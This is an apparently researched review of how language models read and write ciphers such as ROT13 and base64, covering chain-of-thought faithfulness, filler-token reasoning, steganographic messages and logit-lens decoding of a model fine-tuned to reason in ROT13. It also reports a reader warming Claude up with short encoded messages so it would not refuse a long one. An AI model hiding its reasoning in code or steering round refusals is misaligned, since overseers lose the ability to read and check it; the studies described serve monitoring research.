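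The likely words are weak evidence for this, because knowledge of English would also be enough to recover them. If errors in different letters are independent, 16 perfect chains in 100 imply about 77% accuracy per letter, or one or two wrong letters in a typical seven-letter word. A reader can usually recover "mariner" despite that many errors, without looking at the ciphertext again. GPT-4 presumably made the 34 repairs at rot-4 this way. It may also have had more errors to repair at rot-4, where it could shift a letter in the wrong direction.

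The unlikely words are much stronger evidence. GPT-4 repaired 19 faulty chains at ROT13 but only one at rot-4, from a similar number of failures. Knowing which English words are likely could not help it turn a misspelled chain into "jsxrouw", so the missing letters had to come from the ciphertext. GPT-4 is also very unlikely to have memorised such strings whole, so any direct route probably worked on single letters or short chunks, at least for these words.

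Research on other tasks makes the idea more plausible. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by Google's Gemma-2-9B, altered one step, and had the model continue from the altered text. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems and 40.9% on a harder set of reasoning tasks. A gap remained when they altered both sets in the same way. Models seem to ignore a bad step when they can reach the answer without it, and GPT-4 could often decode ROT13 without writing any steps. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports finding silently corrected errors only on problems the models had probably seen in training.

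The closest evidence from inside a network comes from *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which studied Llama-2 7B on logic puzzles about invented creatures ("Lempuses are tumpuses"). Several attention heads, the units that copy information between positions, wrote the answer into the final vector in parallel. Some took it from the reasoning the model had written, and others directly from the question.

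That is the arrangement the two-route hypothesis requires, but in a different model and task. For ciphers, the only evidence for the hypothesis is GPT-4's behaviour. Researchers could test it in an open model by blocking the final line's access to the ciphertext while leaving the written letters in place. If the direct route exists, the ROT13 repairs of nonsense words should then disappear.

### Which part of the writing helps?

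A chain of thought gives the network both extra passes and text to read back, and either could explain the gain. To separate the two effects, Prabhakar and colleagues kept the numbered lines but had GPT-4 write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, as in f → *. In one version, the example in the prompt showed only asterisks. In another, it showed the decoded letters first, then repeated the lines with asterisks, and the researchers told GPT-4 to think of the correct letter without writing it down.

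In both versions, accuracy fell back to roughly the level of the standard prompt. GPT-4 often answered with words that suited the topic, such as "encryption", "Javascript" and "Instagram". Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 needed the decoded letters written out and could not work them out internally. The result also rules out the simpler explanation that writing out the steps helps only by solving the spelling problem, because GPT-4 still copied each ciphertext letter onto its own line and did no better.

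GPT-4 did about as well with an incorrect worked example as with a correct one. One test replaced the example's decoded letters with random ones, so that f, g, n and l supposedly became w, a, b and i but still spelled "stay". In another, the instructions said rot-13 while the example used a shift of 14. GPT-4 apparently took the format from the example and the cipher from its name and description. Examples also did little for GPT-4o in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, where 50 examples covering every letter of the alphabet barely improved its performance on shifts of 6, 9 and 12 when it could write only the answer.

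Writing correct intermediate text doesn't always lead to a correct answer either. In the same benchmark, GPT-4o had to write a full table of letter pairs before its answer. All the tables it produced in a readable format were correct, but on ordinary text it then scored only 10% at a shift of 6 and 2% at a shift of 9. It also wrote Python functions that decoded or encoded every message correctly when the researchers ran them, but writing them didn't improve its own answers. When GPT-4o could choose its own format, it listed the message's letters one by one for decoding and got 80% and 68% of ordinary texts right at those two shifts. For encoding, it wrote no steps and scored zero at both.

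Given a table of every letter pair, the model still has to split the message into letters and look each one up during the passes that produce the answer. The asterisk lines split the message but don't include the decoded letters. Listing the message's decoded letters in order does both the splitting and the lookup, so the model only has to put the letters together.

### Models trained to reason

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated several of the *Embers* tests on o1-preview. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning but reported its length in tokens, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty.

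On shift ciphers, o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. GPT-4, decoding ROT13 without writing out steps, scored 51% and 13%. Reasoning training greatly raised the scores, but accuracy still depended heavily on how probable the sentence was.

The effect of shift frequency was much weaker. On high-probability sentences, o1-preview decoded rot-12 and ROT13 about equally well, whereas GPT-4 had shown a wide gap between them. On medium- and low-probability sentences, o1-preview did better on ROT13. Even where accuracy was almost the same, it used far more tokens for rot-12. The rarer shift was therefore still harder for it, but the extra reasoning kept accuracy nearly equal on high-probability sentences.

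McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining effect of probability. The model may, like GPT-4, drift towards likely text as it writes. It may also work through several lines of reasoning and select the one whose answer looks most plausible.

Reasoning models from early 2025 showed signs of the second problem. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* reports that Alibaba's QwQ-32B repeatedly treated its decoded nonsense words as possible mistakes because they weren't English, and ran out of tokens before settling on an answer. DeepSeek-R1 also treated "rakibo zlmqwe" as a possible mistake, but did decode it. When asked to encode the same string, R1 failed all five times. It could get the individual letters right and still get the final string wrong, and four of its five answers had two neighbouring letters swapped. A bias towards English doesn't explain this error, since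 the correct answer, "udnler coptzh", was also nonsense. R1 seems to have gone wrong when combining single letters into tokens.

Reasoning training also helped models that had to work out the cipher for themselves. Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, showed 18 models three pairs of plaintext and ciphertext and asked them to decode a new message, with an exact match required:

| Model | ROT13 | Atbash |
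|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 32% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 73% | 59% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 60% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (chat) | 83% | 75% |

R1 improved on V3 by about as much on Atbash, the rarer code, as on ROT13. o1 reversed the usual order, so practice with a code no longer predicted its scores in any simple way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on ROT13 without special training for long reasoning.

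Long messages remained a weakness even for the easiest shift. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet move each letter of a string one place forward, with no tools. The models were nearly perfect on short strings and then collapsed over a fairly narrow range of lengths. If each letter carried the same independent risk of error, accuracy would decline more gently. Hou and colleagues describe the actual pattern with a formula for the chance of getting all N letters right:

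P(all correct) = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N − 1))

Here β₀ is the basic error rate and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each added letter. Independent errors correspond to α = 1, which the data ruled out for every model and task. A small increase in α greatly lowers accuracy. If β₀ is 0.1%, a model with α = 1 would get 94% of 60-letter strings and 90% of 100-letter strings right, while a model with α = 1.05 would get 34% of the 60-letter strings and almost none of the 100-letter strings right. Other formulas with a sharp drop fit about equally well, so the cause of the drop can't be inferred from this formula. Each reply also had to cover ten strings, which may have made the task harder than a single message of the same length.

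Written reasoning still relies on the network to convert individual letters. In the DeepSeek reasoning that Sweigart published, the model split the message into letters and worked out the first one by arithmetic: P is the 16th letter, 16 + 13 = 29, and 29 mod 26 is 3, or C. For the letters after that, it wrote only the result, as in "L -> Y".

### Do silent steps still fail?

Prabhakar and colleagues took their asterisk test as a sign that models of the time could not reason silently without special training. Similarly, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) noted in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler tokens, meaningless text such as a row of dots before the answer. But they warned that larger models might behave differently.

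Some models now answer more accurately when filler text separates the question from the answer. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) used dots or counting sequences as filler. With it, DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to 72% on questions that combine a fact with a sum (the age at which Mozart died plus 93), and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Using the logit lens, the team found the intermediate values at the filler positions. When they replaced the stored activations at those positions with ones from another question, the model's output moved towards that question's answer, which shows that the model was using the intermediate values.

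GPT-4 had to write its own asterisks, whereas most of these tests supplied the dots in the prompt. That difference probably isn't decisive, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 improved from 29% to 46% on the equations when it wrote its own counting sequence.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 leading models and found that filler produced gains of up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the choice of filler. Filler still helped much less than ordinary written reasoning. In one multiplication test with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the gain persisted even when the filler positions had no access to the question, so some of the improvement must come from something other than extra work on the problem.

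The 2024 conclusion therefore holds for GPT-4 but not for language models in general. We don't yet know whether it holds for ciphers, because neither of the 2026 studies included one. In the most similar task, the model had to recall a word and name a particular letter in it, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on this task from 61% to 70%. Filler adds positions but no layers, so it could help a model that decodes several letters in parallel more than one that counts through the alphabet.

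## How do models read base64 and other byte encodings?

A model can read ROT13 with a table of 26 letters, but no such table works for base64, because one base64 character can encode parts of two letters. To decode base64 by rule, a model has to work out where each group of four characters starts before it can combine neighbouring characters.

The arithmetic is short. If v₁ to v₄ are the table values of the four characters in a group, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, the three original bytes are:

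byte 1 = 4 × v₁ + ⌊v₂ / 16⌋

byte 2 = 16 × (v₂ mod 16) + ⌊v₃ / 4⌋

byte 3 = 64 × (v₃ mod 4) + v₄

For "TWFu", these lines turn 19, 22, 5 and 46 back into 77, 97 and 110, the byte values of "Man". Each byte depends on only two characters, but a different line computes each one, so a model that mistracks the position within the group will apply the wrong line.

Tokenisation makes it easy to lose track of where each group of four base64 characters begins, because the tokeniser splits text without regard to those groups. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Bq89mp", which becomes "Bq", "89" and "mp" because the tokeniser merges two digits in a row into one token. A two-character token carries 12 bits, or one and a half bytes. If "Bq89" is a group, its middle byte is split between the first two tokens.

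Hexadecimal is more regular than base64 because it writes each byte as two characters from 0–9 and A–F. The letter c is always 63, and the word "cat" is always 636174. A token can still split a pair, but the model has no larger groups to track.

### Common words as chunks

A model could read a lot of base64 without doing any of this arithmetic. A common word has few enough base64 spellings to memorise, and some strings hardly vary. JSON, a format that programs use for labelled data, usually opens with a curly bracket and a quotation mark, so its base64 form starts with "eyJ" whenever the first label begins with a letter. *Base64Bench*, an October 2025 benchmark of how well models read and write base64, gives the longer example of `{"instance_id":`, which always becomes "eyJpbnN0YW5jZV9pZCI6" at the start of a string. A model may have seen the two often enough to connect them.

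Tokenisation sometimes makes base64 easier for a model to decode. Six spaces in a row become "ICAgICAg", which is a single token in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied. The token covers exactly two four-character groups, so the model can learn its meaning as it would learn the meaning of a word.

Knowing chunks like these would not be enough to decode a random password. There are 238,328 possible three-character groups of letters and digits, and a table of whole groups would need an entry for each. But each decoded byte depends on only two base64 characters, so three tables of 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each position in the group, could decode any base64 string. This makes it harder to say whether a model has memorised base64 or learned the algorithm. A model with those three tables has memorised something, but it still has to track its position and look up the right pair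 of characters, which is most of the algorithm.

### How well do models do it?

*Base64Bench* began with an accidental observation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was writing a fictional transcript in which an AI agent ran a program to encode a JSON record in base64. No program ran, so Gemini made up the output, which was nearly correct. It decoded to the right ID and timestamp. One underscore had become a hyphen, and most of the other errors were in a long random key. A model relying on familiar chunks would make errors there, although Gemini also got substantial parts of the key right.

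One string proves little, so the author generated 1,700 of them, 50 for each of 34 types of data. The types ranged from common words, web addresses and error messages to imitation passwords and encryption keys. Each model had to encode every string and decode every string, replying with the result alone and using no reasoning or tools. (GPT-5 ran on its minimal reasoning setting, since OpenAI's interface does not allow it to be zero.)

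The score is based on edit distance, scaled by length so that a perfect match scores 1. For encoding tasks, the benchmark decodes the model's attempt, then compares the result with the original. An attempt that isn't valid base64 scores zero, even if it is close to the correct encoding.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of all the tasks exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5 came next with 65.8%. Many of the failures were nearly right. When answers needed a similarity of only 0.95 to pass, the two Claude models passed 91.6% and 89.7% of the tasks. These models are from 2025 and weren't necessarily the best of that year, because Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 refused too many tasks, or triggered safety filters too often, to be scored.

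Most of the models decoded better than they encoded, as GPT-4 did with ROT13. But Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 were better at encoding, so the difficulty of writing unlikely strings doesn't hold back every model.

Newer models rarely fail on short messages. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, studied how models hide messages in ordinary prose, and as a control they tested three models on texts that contained the message as a plain base64 or hexadecimal string:

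| Model | Base64 (of 87) | Hexadecimal (of 56) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 55 |

Hexadecimal is in theory the easier code, but the differences here are too small to show which is easier for the models. The scoring also compared only letters and ignored capitalization, so it didn't penalize case errors that *Base64Bench* would have counted.

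### Random strings

*Base64Bench* tested models on both familiar text and random data. Nearly all the models could encode common words and technical phrases, and even the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, encoded some of the words. The small models failed on anything random, which suggests that they were mostly recalling memorized chunks. Larger models did better on random data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters and perfectly encoded 42% of them.

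Those strings can't have been in the model's training data, and predicting likely English doesn't help decode them. The model decoded 58% of the 130-character strings without a mistake, which implies an accuracy of about 99.6% per character if errors are independent. The same calculation for encoding gives about 99.3%.

None of the models could encode the imitation private keys, which were about 1,700 characters long, or the longest strings, which were about 3,200. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded one string of about 800 characters and was the only model to decode any random strings of that length or more. It also decoded one of the private keys without a mistake.

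The author concludes that the larger models handle base64 at least partly by an algorithm. That seems right if "algorithm" includes small lookup tables applied in the correct order. The results rule out memorization of whole strings and make it unlikely that the models relied on familiar words. They don't show whether the models compute with bits or have learned what each pair of characters produces in each position.

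Rare shifts helped with this kind of question for shift ciphers, but standard base64 has no rare version. An experimenter could make one by shuffling the 64 characters in the table and putting the new table in the prompt. A model that had learned the steps separately from the table should still decode strings correctly, while one that had learned what pairs of ordinary base64 characters decode to should fail, perhaps by decoding with the usual table.

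Skill at base64 also doesn't seem to come from a general ability with codes. In *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Gross, Kaya and colleagues (2025) had four models write 15 common words in each of ten codes, once from the plain word and once from its dictionary definition. GPT-5 got all 30 base64 answers right. Google's Gemma 2 9B got 16 right in base64 but none in ROT13 or rot-3, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B got one right in base64, five in ROT13 and 12 in rot-3. Because the words were common, Gemma could have produced its 16 from memory. Its layers also behaved differently for base64, with no English word appearing before the code. Its zeros in ROT13 and rot-3 somewhat understate its ability, since an answer with one wrong character counted as a failure and Gemma often came that close. Still, two models of similar size had clearly learned different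 codes, as one would expect if each code needs its own practice.

### Damaged strings

A reader of *Base64Bench* replied with an odd case. The reader had given Claude Sonnet 4.5 a long, corrupted message in base64, after warming it up with short ones so that it wouldn't refuse. The message starts with a decorative symbol, "4p+Q" in base64, and then the word "CTENIDADE", which starts with "Q1RF". But the string contains only one Q where it needs two:

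`4p+Q1RFTklEQURFIFY6IFNVUFJFTUUg`

A program that decodes this in groups of four characters gets the symbol right but then loses alignment. The next group, "1RFT", doesn't decode to text, and the output after it is gibberish. Claude identified the symbol, misread the damaged word as "CANDIDATE", and then correctly decoded "V: SUPREME SOVEREIGNTY OVERLAP".

So the model can't have been counting in fours from the beginning of the string. It must have found the grouping again from the characters themselves. A model that recognises chunks would do this without any extra step, because a chunk such as "IFNVUFJF" gives ordinary text (" SUPRE") in only one alignment. A model that used the arithmetic could also do it, if it could detect which alignment gives sensible letters. Either way, the model seems to use how likely the decoded text is to help find the groups, as well as to help work out doubtful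 words.

Claude also corrected some of the writer's mistakes. Near the end, the base64 reads "the obit of the Wab". Claude silently changed "obit" to "orbit" but kept "Wab", adding a note that it should probably be "Web". GPT-4 did something similar in ROT13 when it wrote "own" for "owl", though here the correction was probably what the writer meant.

The benchmark's author doubts that this kind of repair would work for random data. If a character is missing from an encryption key, the model has no familiar words to help it line up the rest. An easy test would be to delete one character from strings the model can otherwise decode, then compare its results on English and random letters. A single conversation with a model that had already done several practice rounds doesn't show how often such repairs succeed.

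### Calculating in base64

Decoding a string and computing with its contents are separate tasks. The sum "12+34" is "MTIrMzQ=" in base64, and the answer, "46", is "NDY=". The digit 4 is encoded differently in the two strings because it is the second character of "34" but the first of "46". The model can't add the numbers column by column until it has recovered the digits. It then has to do the sum and, if the answer must also be in base64, encode the result.

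*Base64Bench* mentions a test in which GPT-4o got much worse at addition when it had to reason in base64. GPT-4o can add, so the encoding must have caused the drop, but the drop alone doesn't show at which stage the encoding interfered. *All Code, No Thought* found a similar gap between models' ability to translate a code and their ability to reason in it.

The reader with the corrupted message had noticed that models make more spelling mistakes in base64 than usual, and suggested two reasons. Models may use the same machinery for base64 as for spelling, in which case only spelling should get worse. Or decoding may take up capacity that the model needs for everything else, in which case all tasks should get worse. The drop in addition accuracy fits the second explanation better, although addition depends on getting each digit right, so a problem with spelling out digits would lower it too.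 Giving the model the addition problem in base64 and letting it answer in plain text would at least remove the encoding step from the comparison.

### What features respond to base64?

All of this evidence comes from what models write. The best-known evidence from inside a network is older and comes from a tiny model. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons in its feed-forward network. Single neurons were hard to interpret because many responded to unrelated things. The neuron that best matched base64, for example, also responded to computer code, web addresses and HTML labels. So the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that keeps only a few features active at a time, to break the neurons' activity down into features.

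With a limit of 512 features, a single feature was active on every token of base64 strings, and it raised the probability of short base64 tokens such as "Qg" and "zA". With a limit of 4,096, this feature split into three.

The first of the three features responded mostly to letters within base64 strings, and the second to single digits. Both predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gave much less weight to another digit. This is because the tokeniser merges two digits in a row into one token, so a single-digit token can't be followed by another digit, even in a random string.

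The third feature was active on some base64 strings and not on others, with no obvious pattern. thebasepoint (2023), who co-wrote the paper, reported that their colleague Brian Chen noticed the feature responded strongly to "ICAg", the base64 code for three spaces. He then ran the feature's examples through an ordinary base64 decoder, and every one decoded to readable text, usually bits of computer code.

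In the paper's more careful version of the test, the team took the passages that activated each of the three features most strongly. A passage may begin in the middle of a group, so they searched each one for the stretch that decoded to the most printable characters. The passages for the third feature contained stretches that decoded to text, while none of the top passages for the other two did. Searching for the most readable stretch could make any string look more meaningful than it is, but the team searched the passages for all three features the same way.

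The small model could tell base64-encoded text from encoded random bytes without decoding it. The codes for basic English characters are all below 128, so the first of every four base64 characters must be a capital letter or one of a to f. When the bytes are random, it can be any of the 64 characters. Encoded computer code also contains many instances of "ICAg", which encodes three spaces, because code is full of indentation. The feature shows that the model distinguished encoded text from encoded noise and used the difference to predict the next token, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it could tell what the text said.

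The features seem to be a property of the model rather than of the method. In a second model, trained from a different random starting point, the researchers found a base64 feature whose activity closely matched that of the main base64 feature in the first model (correlation 0.85). They also found a separate feature for hexadecimal.

There is much less evidence about base64 features in larger models. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, lists one in layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B under the label "references to base64 encoding". GPT-4o-mini generated the label, and the page shows no passages that activate the feature, so a visitor can't check it. The tokens that the feature promotes, which include "dbg", "ProcessEvent" and "Nail", do little to clarify what it represents. Even if the label is correct, the feature might respond to articles that discuss base64, in which case it would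 not be evidence about decoding.

### Why could Claude read Byzantine musical notation?

One strange case of decoding involves a rarely used shift cipher based on Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character. The letter a, for example, is 97. The cipher adds a fixed amount to the number of every letter in a message, which turns the letters into characters from other alphabets or symbols that most people have never seen.

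In *À la recherche du sens perdu*, Erziev (2025) tried 4,342 encodings of this sort on 14 models. The message was always "say abracadabra", either alone or after the plain word "decipher". A model counted as understanding an encoding if its reply contained a word within three edits of "abracadabra". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning off, understood 301 of the encodings without the hint and 1,299 with it. Every other model understood far fewer. Llama 3.3 70B understood 29 of the 1,445 it received with the hint, GPT-4o 13 of 1,416, and two of the smallest models none.

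One of the ranges that worked was the block of Byzantine musical symbols. *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?*, a blog post from March 2025, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on six messages at each of a range of offsets, where the offset is the amount added to each letter's number. The prompt asked for only the plaintext and did not mention the offset. Claude could work out small offsets, and its accuracy fell as the offset grew, much as one would expect if its training had included only small shifts. But its accuracy was almost perfect at an offset of 118,784, which turns letters into Byzantine notation.

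The post suggests that models can decode these letters because of how they are split into tokens. Computers store Unicode characters as bytes, and a rare symbol usually takes several tokens because the tokeniser has no single entry for it. In o200k, a public tokeniser from OpenAI, almost every encoded letter in this range becomes three tokens. The first two are always the same, and the third goes up by one with each letter, so a, b and c give tokens 94, 95 and 96. Only m breaks the pattern. A model could ignore the first two tokens and read the third with a table of 26 entries, just as in ROT13.

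The regularity comes from the way Unicode characters turn into bytes. In any character that takes more than one byte, the last byte depends only on the remainder when the character's number is divided by 64. Since 118,784 is a multiple of 64, adding it to a letter's number doesn't change the remainder, so "a" ends in byte 161, "b" in 162, and so on. With an offset one larger, "a" would end in the byte that normally goes with "b". The post reports that Claude failed at offsets one or two larger, so Claude seems to have learned a fixed table from bytes to letters rather than a general rule for shifting them.

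This is a conjecture, and the post's author acknowledges its gaps. A token's number is only a label, and the model's input doesn't show that 95 comes after 94. For the pattern to matter, the embeddings of these tokens would also have to be arranged regularly, which the author did not check. Anthropic keeps Claude's tokeniser secret, and it may split the symbols differently. GPT-4o could also read some messages at an offset one larger, which a fixed table wouldn't explain.

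Erziev's results show that regular last bytes aren't enough. All 4,342 encodings have them, because every offset is a multiple of 64, yet Claude understood fewer than a third of the encodings even with the hint. The bytes at the front must matter too, perhaps because the tokeniser merges some of them with the last byte and hides the pattern. The last byte does seem to be necessary, or at least very helpful, since Claude's success rate dropped to 0.9% when Erziev moved the information about the letter to the front of the character. Erziev also suggested that tokenisation partly explains how Claude understands the encodings, and that the model discards the repeated tokens as filler and then guesses the substitution, but called this "pure speculation".

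It is also unclear where a model would have learned the table. The post's author could not think of a source in the training data. Daniel Paleka, a researcher, pointed out that the last byte is always 64 more than the letter's number, which is also the distance between capital letters and the control characters that computers use for signals such as "new line". The model might be treating the first two tokens like a held-down control key. Another possible source is Unicode's tag characters, an invisible copy of the basic alphabet that, as Erziev notes, some models can read. Their last two bytes match those of the Byzantine symbols letter for letter, so learning to read tag characters might help a model read the Byzantine symbols, if tag characters are common enough in training text to learn from.

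Claude's weights are private, so researchers can't look for the table directly. Llama 3.3 would be a better subject because its tokeniser and weights are public, although it decoded only a few dozen of the encodings. Researchers could check whether the embeddings of those last-byte tokens are arranged in alphabetical order, and whether swapping one for another changes the letter that Llama outputs.

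## Where in the network does the plaintext appear?

Two studies from late 2025 applied the logit lens, which runs a layer's activations through the model's final output step, to general language models working with encoded text. Both found English words in layers before the ones that produce the ciphertext. But both looked mostly at models writing encoded text, where the model starts from the plaintext and converts it. There is much less evidence about how models read encoded text.

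### A model that reasons in ROT13

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, wanted to study a model whose written reasoning was in code. Prompting didn't produce one. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models failed to reason legibly in ROT13, even about the capital of Hawaii. (Claude 3.5 Haiku could do it, but its weights are private.)

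The researchers trained a model to reason in ROT13, starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model with 80 layers. They collected its answers to real users' questions, converted the reasoning in each answer to ROT13, and left the final reply in English. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 85,500 of these examples. They did this by training a small add-on to the weights, without changing the input embeddings or the final output step.

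The test set had 50 questions about state capitals, each with two hidden steps. For example, to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California before it can answer Sacramento. It answered 72% of the questions correctly. Its encoded reasoning named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time, allowing for misspellings, which were common. The answer key has some mistakes (it lists Elizabeth Blackwell's birthplace as New York instead of Bristol, England), so the 72% is approximate. The decoding results don't depend on the key, because they compare the lens's output with the model's own text.

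For each word of the reasoning, Fang and Marks calculated the probability the lens assigned to the English word that the model was about to complete in ROT13. This probability peaked in the later-middle layers, around layer 58.

One question was about the birthplace of the US president in 1905. With the weaker guesses removed, the layer-58 readout includes "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". The model had written all the words in ROT13, which leaves digits unchanged, so only the date was already readable.

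The readouts also contain fragments such as "gest" and "itals" where the reasoning had "biggest" and "capitals". These look like the part of a word left to write after the model has written the beginning. If so, the layer represents how much of the word is left as well as the general topic. Other matches are looser, such as "indeed" where the reasoning had "definitely". At layer 40, a Chinese word for "so" appears, followed by "therefore", where the reasoning had "So".

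### Recovering whole passages

Fang and Marks next tried to reconstruct the full reasoning without using the cipher's rule. They took the lens's top word for each token the model wrote and dropped repeats. They gave the result to a small model, Llama-8B, described it as a corrupted transcript, and asked for a legible version. A larger model, Llama-70B, compared this version with the true reasoning and scored the similarity from 0 to 10.

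In one baseline, the grader received the raw ROT13 text, and in the other it received transcripts from two randomly chosen questions. The random pairs are a demanding comparison because all 50 questions ask for a state capital, so any two transcripts will share much of their wording.

Transcripts from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging the lens over layers 54 to 62 hardly helped. Keeping only the layer-58 words that passed a confidence threshold helped significantly, presumably because a paraphraser can fill in a missing word more easily than it can recognise a wrong one.

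Fang and Marks call the pipeline fully unsupervised, but they knew layer 58 was a good choice because they had compared every layer with the true translation. Someone facing an unknown code couldn't do that, though they could try each layer and keep the one that gave readable English.

The paraphrasing step also adds material. In one example, the encoded reasoning named Hillary Clinton as secretary of state in 2009, but the readout contained the fragment "Cond", and Llama-8B produced a passage about Condoleezza Rice serving under George W. Bush. In the Sally Ride example, Llama-8B added her birth year, 1951, which is correct but appears nowhere in the reasoning. So some of the reconstruction, and perhaps some of the score, comes from Llama-8B's training. The "Cond" fragment could be noise, or it could be a trace of a second candidate that never appeared in the encoded reasoning, since Rice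 held the office until January 2009.

### Earlier signs of the plaintext

An appendix to the same paper suggests that the plaintext is present long before layer 58. Fang and Marks built a probe for each person and state by recording the model's activations on the name in plain English and subtracting its activations on random words. They measured how closely the activations during the ROT13 reasoning matched each probe. The match was closest where the encoded text mentioned the right name. This pattern was clearest around layer 20, a quarter of the way through the network, and declined slowly after that.

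These probes were built without any ciphertext, so they couldn't have learned the ROT13 letter table themselves, which is the usual worry about using probes on ciphers. The result is therefore good evidence that the model's activations on an encoded name resemble its activations on the plain one. It also suggests that the information is present nearly 40 layers before the layer where the output step reads it best.

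However, a probe for California responds to the concept rather than the spelling, so a model answering a question about Sally Ride might represent California whether or not it has decoded "Pnyvsbeavn". The peak at the mention itself makes this less of a problem, but it doesn't show whether the model is reading the letters already in the text or preparing the ones still to come.

A more basic reservation, which Fang and Marks raise themselves, is that they fine-tuned the model only lightly, on translations of its own English reasoning. The model could easily fit that data by keeping its original computation and adding an encoding step near the end. The lens would then find English in the middle layers because training had left it there. A code that a model developed during reinforcement learning might not map onto English word by word, and the activations behind it might also be further from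 English.

### Models with no special training

Gross and colleagues avoided this problem by using models as their developers released them. In their writing test, with 15 common words and ten codes, the prompts included two or three worked examples and told the models to give only the answer. The number of exact matches out of 30 was:

| Code | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
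| ROT13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Caesar (rot-3) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Atbash | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Vigenère (shift varies with a keyword) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Leetspeak (look-alike digits) | 12 | 24 | 13 | 30 |
| Pig Latin | 6 | 13 | 8 | 29 |
| Rail fence (letters reordered) | 2 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Morse code | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Base64 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 30 |

All of these scores measure how well the models write in code. Llama's zero in ROT13 means that it never correctly turned a word such as "water" into "jngre", but does not show how well it could read "jngre". Gross and colleagues had the three open models translate from code into English for the logit lens analysis, but they give no accuracy figures for that direction.

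The paper applies the lens only to prompts that the model answered correctly. For Llama, this leaves three codes in the writing direction, none of them a shift cipher. The paper's most detailed examples are in Leetspeak, which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits and leaves the rest unchanged.

When Llama wrote "water" as "w4t3r", the English word was readable at layers 22 to 24. It started to break up at layer 28 and turned into code only in the last two layers. For the first output token, the readout went from "water" to "wat", "wa" and finally "w". For the next token, it went from "ate" to "4". The readout of the ROT13 reasoning also contained leftover fragments of plaintext words.

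The other models followed a similar order at different depths:

| Model and task | Layers in the model | English word readable | Code readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, writing Leetspeak | 32 | 22–24 | 31–32 |
| Qwen 3 8B, writing Leetspeak | 36 | 32 (first signs at 27) | 35–36 |
| Gemma 2 9B, writing Leetspeak | 42 | 33 | 40 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, writing ROT13 | 80 | best near 58 | later layers |

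The figures for the three smaller models come from a few individual prompts, while the 70B model's figure is an average over 50 transcripts. But in all four models, the word appears first and the letters appear close to the end of the network.

Gemma was an exception. When it wrote in base64, the lens showed neither the English word nor any pieces of it, and the first readable output was the first two characters of the code. We would expect this if Gemma had memorised the words' base64 forms, since going directly from "water" to "d2F0ZXI=" would need no spelling stage. But Gemma's readouts also gave high probabilities to tokens in the early layers whatever the token was, so the lens seems to work less well on this model, and the word's absence from the readouts is weak evidence that Gemma skipped it.

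### Reading a word all at once

When the models were reading encoded text, the lens showed complete English words and no single letters. Gross and colleagues conclude that the models do not translate letter by letter.

The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The experiment used 15 words that each fit in one token, so the correct answer was always a single token. The lens shows which tokens a layer favours as output, and the task never required the model to output "w" and then "a". A model could decode the letters one at a time at the ciphertext positions, assemble them, and produce the same readout at the answer position.

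By contrast, *ALICE* found that the plaintext appears gradually in its purpose-built solver of substitution ciphers, a network that outputs letters. Probes on the solver's 12 layers recover frequent letters first, common words in the intermediate layers, and a coherent sentence only in the deepest ones. The solver has to work out an unknown key, which is harder than undoing ROT13, but the result still illustrates how much a readout depends on the form of the output.

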